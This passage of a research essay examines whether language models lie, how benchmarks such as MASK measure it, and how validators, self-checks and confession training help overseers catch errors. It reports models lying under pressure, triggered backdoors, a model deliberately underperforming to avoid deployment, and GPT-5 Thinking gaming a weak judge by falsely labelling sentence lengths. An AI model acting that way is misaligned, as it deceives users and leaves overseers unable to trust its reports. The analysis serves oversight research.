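2. Ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes/no facts, also ask two related questions, to check that the answers fit together. If they do, call the answer the model's belief, *B*.
3. Have another model extract the claim from each reply, then compare *S* with *B*.

P(lie) = scenarios in which *S* contradicts *B* ÷ all scenarios.

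When a model's answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent, MASK classifies it as having "no belief". MASK counts neither these cases nor evasive replies as lies. It can therefore distinguish a model with no settled answer from one that contradicts its settled answer, which the original snowballing experiment could not do.

Among ten well-known models, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of them was openly honest in more than 46% of scenarios. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases, so the individual rates contain some error.

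Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the correlation with honesty, because only a model with consistent answers can lie by this definition, and larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often.

The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's statements with a message meant to remove the pressure, then asked whether it had been honest. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lying. Lies probably outnumbered honest statements, which could have inflated the match rate. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard (updated September 2025), 25–35% of replies are evasive or come from models without a consistent belief. If GPT-4o was similar here, a model that always said it had lied would have matched roughly 60–70% of the labels.

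The leaderboard scores models by the share of 500 private scenarios in which they did not lie. Evasion counts as not lying, so a model can score 95% without telling the truth 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3%, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 53.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. All three came out in spring 2025, so newer models were not honest by default.

The lying rates xAI reports fell sharply after it changed what counts as a lie. *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which follows the original grading, reports rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI later stopped counting replies in which the model is obviously playing a role. With that change, the rate is 0.67% in *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and 1.90% for the newer model in *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Because the models and the grading changed together, and the figures are the developer's own, the drop could reflect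 greater honesty, more lenient scoring or both. Scoring the same model both ways would show how much the grading change affects the rate.

There is a reasonable case for excluding role play. According to Scale AI, about half of the disinformation prompts directly ask for a position that contradicts the model's belief, as do 15–25% of the prompts in other categories. A model that writes what the user asked for may produce text that deceives other people, but it isn't deceiving the user about what it believes. However, a grader could use the exclusion to excuse real dishonesty as acting.

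### Is a snowballed claim a lie?

A snowballed claim, like a false statement in MASK, contradicts an answer the model gives elsewhere. MASK's prompts give the model a reason to state something false, and the model answers correctly once that reason is gone. But Zhang and colleagues asked plain questions, and nothing in the one about 9677 made a false answer useful to anyone.

In that example, GPT-4 answered the neutral question by saying that 9677 is not prime. Under the MASK definitions, that answer would count as its belief if GPT-4 repeated it consistently, and stating it would be honest though wrong. Only the false factor contradicts another neutral answer, and the pressure to produce it came from GPT-4's own earlier "No". We would still need evidence that the model was trying to make the user believe something it took to be false. MASK can't provide that evidence because Ren and colleagues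 build the intent to mislead into their scenarios instead of testing for it in the model.

The success of step-by-step prompting also counts against misleading. It removed most of GPT-4's errors without any appeal to honesty.

The closest match in MASK is a group of scenarios, making up 11% of the private set, in which a model has already stated a falsehood and the user asks it to confirm the claim. The model's role still gives it a reason to stand by the falsehood, so it could confirm the claim because of the role, consistency with earlier text, or both.

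Anthropic describes a setting in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user would misuse the right ones. Because the error depends on what the user might do with the answer, it is much better evidence that the model is misleading the user than a false factor of a prime number is.

### How do current models rate their own deceptive answers?

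In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each answer from 0 to 1 on *belief* (how likely the answer is to be true) and *commitment* (how firmly the model could defend it). The main tests used Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, classified each response as deceptive or not based on its reasoning and answer.

When told to give false answers, the models reported low belief in them (0.05–0.12) but higher commitment (0.21–0.52). Asking Qwen for maximum certainty on one set of ethical dilemmas nearly doubled its commitment, from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed below 0.1. A reader can therefore infer little from a confident tone about how true the model would rate the same answer.

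Models also gave deceptive answers when nobody asked for a false one, in 8–27% of responses to MASK questions and 11–57% on a benchmark of conflicting incentives. The researchers then copied the answers from Qwen and GLM into a new session and asked for belief ratings again. Deceptive answers received average ratings of 0.16–0.56, compared with 0.77–0.81 for the others, so the original prompt alone doesn't explain the low ratings.

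This resembles the rejection of snowballed claims and is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5-Nano had the right answers available and normally did not flag a response that matched them, so many of the unflagged answers must be correct. Low belief might separate deceptive answers from honest ones, or just wrong answers from right ones. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare deceptive answers with honest mistakes. A snowballed claim would presumably also get a low rating in a new session, whether or not the model had meant to mislead.

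The same researchers found that, after training on unethical choices, Qwen more often predicted that it would give the deceptive one of two responses (48% of the time on the ethical dilemmas, up from 9%). It still recognised 95–99% of deceptive responses when shown them afterwards. Probes could also detect deception from its activations, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that this signal was active while the model generated its response. The model may therefore recognise a finished answer as deceptive through a computation it did not perform while writing it.

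A settled answer should also survive some opposition. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had four models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then challenged each rating with a counterclaim. They varied the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence, each from 1 to 4, and calculated

trust elasticity = shift towards the counterclaim ÷ (authority × evidence).

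On clearly false claims, the averages were low, from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's average was much higher, at 0.73, on claims that were reasonable but worded too absolutely. The division makes verdicts with low averages look somewhat more stable than they are, because a shift of four points under the strongest challenge counts as only 0.25. Still, the same model can have a fairly stable answer to one question and a changeable answer to another, so there may be no general answer to whether its verdicts reflect "beliefs".

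Qi and Lerman also looked for a link between these shifts and the models' internal uncertainty, which they calculated from output probabilities. The necessary probabilities were available for two models, and each showed a significant correlation with a different measure. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.19, so each measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation. This is too weak to identify the particular cases in which a model is "conflicted".

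### Is a later "false" a better guide than the first answer?

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that some later or neutral reply is a better guide to what the model believes than its original answer. A sceptic can object that the model generates a verdict with the same weights and the same process of choosing tokens as the answer, only from a different prompt. The verdict can also be the mistake, as when ChatGPT called 7 + 8 = 15 false. If GPT-4's "no" about the factor 13 shows what it believed, we need to explain why ChatGPT's "false" did not.

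Ren and colleagues would answer that a belief has to be consistent. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and give directions to Paris when someone wants to reach the capital. Checking for consistency is better than trusting one verdict, but asking repeatedly isn't enough to answer the sceptic, because a model that answers "no" to every question about a large number is also consistent. Related questions are a stronger test if a constant reply can't pass them all.

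Asad and colleagues report results that make self-reports harder to trust. They tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time without the trigger, but when it was present, versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87.

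The researchers say that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. But the same models gave the right answers without the trigger, and they rated their false answers in the same reply, with the trigger still in the prompt. The trigger may therefore have changed both the answer and the rating, so a model's high rating of its own answer doesn't show that it lacks the correct one. Asking about the false answers in a new session without the trigger would show whether the models still endorse them.

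The sceptic's argument limits what we can infer about belief, but a model's verdicts can still be used to separate true claims from false ones, even if none of them is a report of what the model "thought" when it wrote the claims. A model can even give the right fact when judging a claim, as GPT-4 did when it corrected John P. Hale's college. It remains doubtful whether a model's ability to produce a fact shows that it was using that fact when it wrote the falsehood.

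### What would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations predict different results if researchers change one condition at a time.

| Change | Unused knowledge | No settled answer | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question about the claim | Verdict stays correct | Verdict changes | Verdict stays correct |
| Remove any reason to mislead | Error remains | Error may come and go | Error disappears |
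| Let the model reason before answering | Error usually disappears | Results vary | Error remains while the reason does |

The easiest test is to reword the question. Researchers could ask whether 13 divides 9677, whether 9677 is a multiple of 13, and whether dividing 9677 by 13 leaves a remainder. Rejecting the factor takes a "no" to the first two questions and a "yes" to the third, so a model that always answers "no" would contradict itself. Simhi and colleagues sampled the same prompt several times, which doesn't test whether the answers stay consistent when the wording changes.

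Asking about the claim before the model has committed to an answer would also help, but only in the same session. In a new session the order doesn't matter, because there is no trace of the original answer. A researcher could first ask whether 13 divides 9677 and, after the model answers no, ask whether 9677 is prime. If the model then calls 9677 composite and gives a different false factor, its commitment to "composite" probably led to the false claim. If it gives 13 again, it is contradicting an answer still in its context, so a lack of access to that answer can't be the reason.

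Changing activations is a stronger test than reading them. Ren and colleagues measured how a model's activations differed when it was told to be honest rather than dishonest, then trained the model to shift its activations in the honest direction. Honesty scores rose by 6.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. For the smaller model, adding an instruction to be honest raised the score more, by 12.2 points.

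Nobody seems to have tried this on snowballed claims. If the shift stopped the model from giving false factors but didn't change its arithmetic on other questions, it would be more plausible that the model was misleading the user. If the shift had no effect but extra reasoning removed the errors, the better explanation would be that the model had knowledge it didn't use. Outside researchers can't access GPT-4's activations, but they could run the experiment on LLaMA2-70B-chat.

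## When can an overseer make use of the disagreement?

An *overseer* is a person or program that has to decide whether to rely on a model's answers. A verdict is useful if it makes the overseer less likely to rely on a wrong answer, even if the overseer doesn't know what the model believed. An overseer who can't check the answers has to decide from the answers and verdicts alone.

### What does a conflict show without an answer key?

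Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, so only one verdict on it is correct. If the validator rejects an answer, the two roles conflict, and exactly one of them has made a mistake, since either the answer or the verdict is wrong. If the validator accepts it, the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *v* the share of verdicts that are wrong, *b* the share of cases in which both are wrong, and *d* the share of cases in which they conflict. Counting the cases with exactly one mistake gives

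*d* = (*e* − *b*) + (*v* − *b*), so *e* + *v* = *d* + 2*b*.

Since *b* can't be negative, the two error rates add up to at least *d*. GPT-4's answers and verdicts on arithmetic conflicted in 24.4% of cases when Li and colleagues tested it in June 2023. Without checking a single sum, we know that its two error rates added up to at least 24.4%, so one of them was at least 12.2%. (A generator error here includes giving a right answer when the prompt asked for a wrong one.)

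Agreement sets no such limit. If the model never contradicts itself, *d* is 0, and *e* and *v* both equal *b*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. At 100%, the model gets everything wrong and approves all of it.

The argument also requires the question to have one right verdict. When Gemma-2-2B treated olives as fruit in its answer but not in its verdict, it arguably used the botanical sense of "fruit" first and the everyday sense second.

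Even when the bound holds, an overseer can't tell from it which role made the mistakes. Suppose the conflict rate is 21.4%. The generator might be wrong 20% of the time, with a validator that rejects 87% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Or the generator might be wrong only 1% of the time, with a validator that rejects all of its errors and 20.6% of its right answers. In the first case 81% of the rejected answers are wrong, and in the second fewer than 5% are. The overseer needs information about the error rates from another source to tell these cases apart.

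### How many errors get through?

An overseer who relies only on accepted answers needs to know how many of those are wrong. Let *r* be the rejection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Wrong answers make up a share *e* of the total, and the validator accepts 1 − *r* of them. Right answers make up 1 − *e*, and it accepts 1 − *f* of those. Therefore

error rate among accepted answers = *e*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

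The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, with an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. The 87% rejection rate is GPT-4's average for snowballed claims. The 8% rate is within the range for small models shown their own natural errors. That experiment counted corrections, however, so the models may have rejected more errors than they corrected.

| | *r* = 87% | *r* = 8% |
|---|---|---|
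| Wrong answers rejected | 174 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 26 of 786 (3.3%) | 184 of 944 (19.5%) |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 174 of 214 (81%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |
| Conflicts | 21.4% | 5.6% |

The weaker validator barely helps the overseer, reducing the error rate among accepted answers only from 20% to 19.5%. But it disagrees with the generator much less often, so someone who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer it.

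An overseer can also use rejections to decide which answers to check. Someone with time to check 214 answers would find 174 errors by checking those that the stronger validator rejected, but only about 43 by choosing at random.

A high false-alarm rate makes rejections less reliable, and it affects acceptances less. If the stronger validator rejected half of the right answers instead of 5%, only 30% of its rejections would be correct. The error rate among accepted answers would still be 6%, but the overseer would lose 400 right answers.

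### Unrelated rejections and unrelated mistakes

Rejections are useless if they are unrelated to whether an answer is right, as with the validator that tosses a coin. Then *r* = *f*, and the formula reduces to *e*.

A validator whose *mistakes* have nothing to do with the generator's mistakes is very different. It gives a wrong verdict equally often on right and wrong answers, so 1 − *r* = *f* = *v*. The error rate among accepted answers is then

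*ev* ÷ [*ev* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *v*)].

If the generator and validator are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both fail on 4% of all answers. Only these wrong answers get through, and they make up 5.9% of the answers the validator accepts.

*Decorrelation* is the degree to which the validator and the generator make mistakes on different cases. It can matter as much as the validator's accuracy. Each validator below correctly judges 800 of the same 1,000 answers.

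| Where the wrong verdicts fall | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on wrong answers | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% |
| Equally often on right and wrong answers | 40 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 5.9% |
| Only on right answers | 0 of 200 | 600 of 800 | 0% |

### Does it help to hide the first answer?

One way to stop a validator from repeating the generator's mistakes is to hide the answer from it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta. The method has four steps:

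1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the checks into account.

In their example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

The researchers varied what the model could see at the third step. In the "joint" version, it wrote and answered the questions with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, it answered them in a new prompt without the draft. In the "factored" version, it answered each question in a separate prompt, also without the draft.

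One test used 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The counts below are calculated from the published averages per question.

| Method | Draft visible during checks | Right names | Wrong names | Names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 33 | 165 | 17% |
| Joint | Yes | 23 | 55 | 29% |
| Two-step | No | 21 | 38 | 36% |
| Factored | No | 21 | 44 | 32% |

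Checking with the draft in view removed two thirds of the wrong names, and hiding the draft removed somewhat more. The paper calls the loss of right names relatively small, but the two-step version lost 12 of 33 right names. If the final lists contained no new names, its rejection rate was 77% and its false-alarm rate was 36%.

Llama answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. If it made mistakes equally often when checking right and wrong names, the formula for unrelated mistakes predicts that 32% of the surviving names would be right. The factored version achieved that figure. The match is partly luck, because a wrong birthplace can still lead to a correct rejection, but it suggests that the checks mostly failed on different cases from the draft.

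Hiding the draft had mixed effects elsewhere. On harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, the share of correct entries rose from 15% with the draft in view to 22% in the factored version. On questions with several short answers, 50% of the model's answers were correct either way, although it found slightly more of the correct answers when it could not see the draft.

In biographies, the share of supported facts was 55.9% without checks, 60.8% in the joint version and 63.7% in the factored version, which hid the draft from the model during the checks. Adding a prompt for the model to compare each check with the draft raised the share to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft gave. A model can keep a false claim even when a check in the same context contradicts it, if nothing prompts it to compare the two.

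On the harder lists, the factored version did better when its checks were open questions (22% right) than when they were yes/no questions (19%). In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a yes/no question whether or not the fact in it was true. This is the opposite of the bias towards "no" that might have inflated the rejection rates for snowballed claims. An open question avoids both biases because the model has to supply the fact itself.

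### Training models to check their own answers

Llama 65B is very old, but later work has built on the method. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their own answers and decline to answer when the check conflicts with the first attempt.

For each training example, the researchers had a model answer a trivia question, then a related checking question without seeing its first answer. The model then answered the original question again with the check in view, and a larger model judged whether the two answers agreed. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the two agreed, or if it was wrong and they conflicted. They also excluded wrong answers from the text the model learned to reproduce, so that training would not reinforce them. The trained model writes the whole sequence in one reply.

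These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA. Every column except the last shows shares of all questions. "Self-consistency" means sampling several answers and declining if they disagree. "Refusal training" teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost to refusals | Answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 22% |
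| Trained self-checking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 13% |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 10% |

The trained model avoided about half of its wrong answers, mostly by declining to answer. It also declined about 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so a false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic for a good validator on trivia.

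Self-consistency did almost as well here without any training. It did much worse with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%, but only to 52.2% after training in self-checking. The researchers say smaller models often couldn't reliably judge whether their own samples agreed.

The training examples also worked poorly for models from another family. Gemma-2-9B, trained on examples made by a Qwen model, declined only 1.5% of questions. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently, though this experiment doesn't test that directly.

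### Can a validator find the right answer?

Rejecting errors makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it doesn't provide correct answers to replace the rejected ones. If a model produces many answers to a question, an overseer could use a score to choose among them. When Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among 1,000 answers for each question, accuracy rose by only 12% in relative terms, to 23.7%.

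They then added the right answer to the candidates whenever the model hadn't produced it. The probe's choice was now right 32.0% of the time. So for about 8% of questions, the probe would have picked the right answer if the model had produced it.

The paper emphasises this lost opportunity, but its figures show a larger one. Someone who always picked a right answer when the samples included one would have reached 44.3%, about 21 points above the probe. Some of the right answers it missed were probably lucky guesses, which a score based on the model's own knowledge couldn't be expected to identify.

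### What if the model reports its own faults?

A developer can train a model to report what it did wrong, instead of asking for a verdict on an answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a further request for a "confession". The model then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

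A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized in training for admitting a fault. Unlike a validator in a new session, the model still has its original work in its context when it confesses.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4%. This is the probability that the model misbehaved *and* did not confess, or *e*(1 − *r*) if *e* is the rate of misbehaviour. The share of misbehaviour that goes unreported is

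1 − *r* = 4.4% ÷ *e*.

If the model misbehaved in half of the trials, it failed to report 8.8% of those cases. If it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to report 44%. The average is therefore of little use for estimating how many faults an overseer would miss, unless the overseer knows the rate of misbehaviour in each test. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that the model confessed nearly 90% of violations in some hacking tests.

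*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction when it had behaved badly. Before training, it was more often unsure in these cases. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because it already made few false confessions.

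Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which models were told that scoring above 50% would prevent their deployment, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. In most of the apparent misses, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold, so an overseer would still learn that the answers were wrong.

False confessions can be common in other models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama confessed to them on 17.5–20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. Each rate comes from only 40 questions. A model can invent citations without special training, so some of these confessions may have been true.

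Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answer, so it could also affect how the model behaves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an added set of weights, which the system switches off while the model writes its answer.

### Is it better to check early?

A validator may also do better if it sees a claim before the model builds on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this with a chain of four agents, each a copy of GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. The agents extracted figures from company accounts, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. The researchers inserted 346 errors into the first agent's work on 140 questions. (These are not snowballed claims in the sense used for GPT-4, since the models did not make them to defend an answer.)

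GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims at each stage without access to the accounts. It caught 72.0% of the errors after the first agent, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the fourth. In the paper's illustration, the original figure gets harder to question at each step, as a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes an 8.3% annual rise and then a sentence about supply problems.

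Other models that checked the first agent's work caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. Without the accounts, they can only notice that a number looks implausible, and many false costs look reasonable. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for any of these models.

Its main result is that 16.2% of the errors survived when a program checked the text after every agent, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could not change anything. The program also compared numbers with reference values, which an overseer without an answer key wouldn't have. GPT-4o's falling detection rate is better evidence for early checks by a model, although it comes from one small, specialised set of inserted errors.

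### When both roles lack the same knowledge

None of these methods can help much if the model lacks the information in both roles. A validator that guesses gives uninformative verdicts, and one that repeats the generator's mistake is slightly worse than no validator. With the earlier figures of *e* = 20% and *f* = 5%, a validator that rejected no wrong answers would raise the error rate among accepted answers from 20% to 20.8%, because it would remove only right ones.

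GPT-4's repeated claim about Willis Smith's college is an example. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may approve wrong answers for this reason, but does not test the warning separately.

The biography experiment supports the warning. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared their method, Chain-of-Verification, with Perplexity, which searches the web. Chain-of-Verification did better on common facts but worse on very rare ones. The systems used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits the idea that asking again helps only if the model has the fact.

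Confessions have the same weakness. OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Deliberate shortcuts were easier to report. Confessions may therefore be most useful for finding faults that the model has the information to recognise. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may also answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but leave out others.

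### What happens if the generator learns to satisfy the validator?

The rejection rate depends on which errors the validator is given. If a developer rewards the generator for answers that the validator accepts, the generator can learn to make errors that the validator misses. The rejection rate may then be far lower after training than the rate measured before it.

An overseer can create a similar problem without any training, by having the model try again until the validator accepts. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets the same 200 wrong on every attempt, and the validator has an 87% chance of rejecting each wrong attempt. After one attempt, 26 wrong answers get through. If the model has up to ten attempts at each question, the chance that the validator rejects all ten wrong answers to a question is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so about 150 wrong answers get through. The error rate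 among accepted answers rises from 3.3% to about 16%. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, but the danger is the same whenever some wrong version eventually passes.

OpenAI directly tested the effect of training. It trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks with strict word counts, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak model that was bad at counting to reward the answers. GPT-5 Thinking learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the weak model became worse at detecting failures as training went on.

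The confessions in the same experiment became more accurate, even though the same weak judge model scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Barak and colleagues explain this with a programming task. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating earns more reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how. If the judge would accept an honest admission more often than a false denial, which it would accept half the time, confessing earns more reward.

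This explanation depends on keeping the two rewards separate. If a developer used confessions to penalise the main answers, training would reward the model for concealing its faults, and the rise in accuracy might not continue. The experiment covered one kind of task, in which a person or program can easily count the words.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained generators to rank answers in the same order as their validators, which could teach the generator the validator's mistakes. If the validator scores a wrong answer above a right one, the training raises the wrong answer in the generator's ranking. The researchers removed such pairs when they had an answer key, but could not do this for unlabelled pairs. The generators still improved on these tasks, where the validator was stronger than the generator before training. A weaker validator would misrank more pairs, and the overseer would have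 fewer known answers with which to catch them.

### What happens if training rewards agreement?

Training a model to agree with itself can remove a conflict either by correcting the role that was wrong or by teaching the mistake to the role that was right. Both count as success if the training measures only agreement. The consistency fine-tuning by Li and colleagues keeps the examples in which answer and verdict agree, including those in which both are wrong.

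On addition and subtraction, the trained validator seemed to accept most of the generator's errors. We can compare it with the original validator using 1,000 hypothetical cases. The generator offers its answer as correct in half of them and as deliberately wrong in the other half. If the deliberately wrong answers are in fact wrong, and the published accuracies apply to these cases, we can use *b* = (*e* + *v* − *d*) ÷ 2 to estimate how many mistakes the two roles share.

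| Per 1,000 cases | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generator mistakes | 166 | 137 |
| Validator mistakes | 257 | 171 |
| Conflicts | 371 | 35 |
| Shared mistakes | 26 | 136 |

Both roles became more accurate, but by far less than the fall in conflicts suggests. The validator rejected about 84% of the generator's mistakes before training but accepted nearly all of them afterwards. These estimates come from rounded averages, and the share could be as low as the three quarters estimated earlier.

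For an overseer, losing these warnings could outweigh the small gain in the generator's accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues avoid this problem by training with an answer key, so the model learns to disagree with itself when its first answer is wrong.

### Do the results carry over to questions nobody can grade?

Researchers measured all of these methods on questions or tasks that people could grade: trivia, lists from databases, company accounts with known figures, and instructions with violations defined in advance. Confession training doesn't need labels, but OpenAI needed them to measure how often the confessions were accurate. None of these studies shows that hiding the draft, training a model to check itself, or asking it to confess works on questions beyond human ability.

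An overseer could measure *r* and *f* on questions with known answers and assume that they stay the same elsewhere. The results of Altinisik and colleagues show why this assumption is risky even among ordinary factual questions. After training on TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B lost about 6% of its right answers there, but about 18% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training also nearly halved the share of wrong answers among the answers the model gave on TriviaQA, but reduced that share only from 56% to 46% on HotpotQA.

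Planting known errors among the answers isn't a reliable substitute either, because models correct many inserted errors while missing most of their own. The closest test on questions without known answers used unanswered Stack Exchange questions. The human reviewers started from answers that the validator had accepted, so the result shows how often those answers were right, but not how many wrong or right answers the validator rejected.
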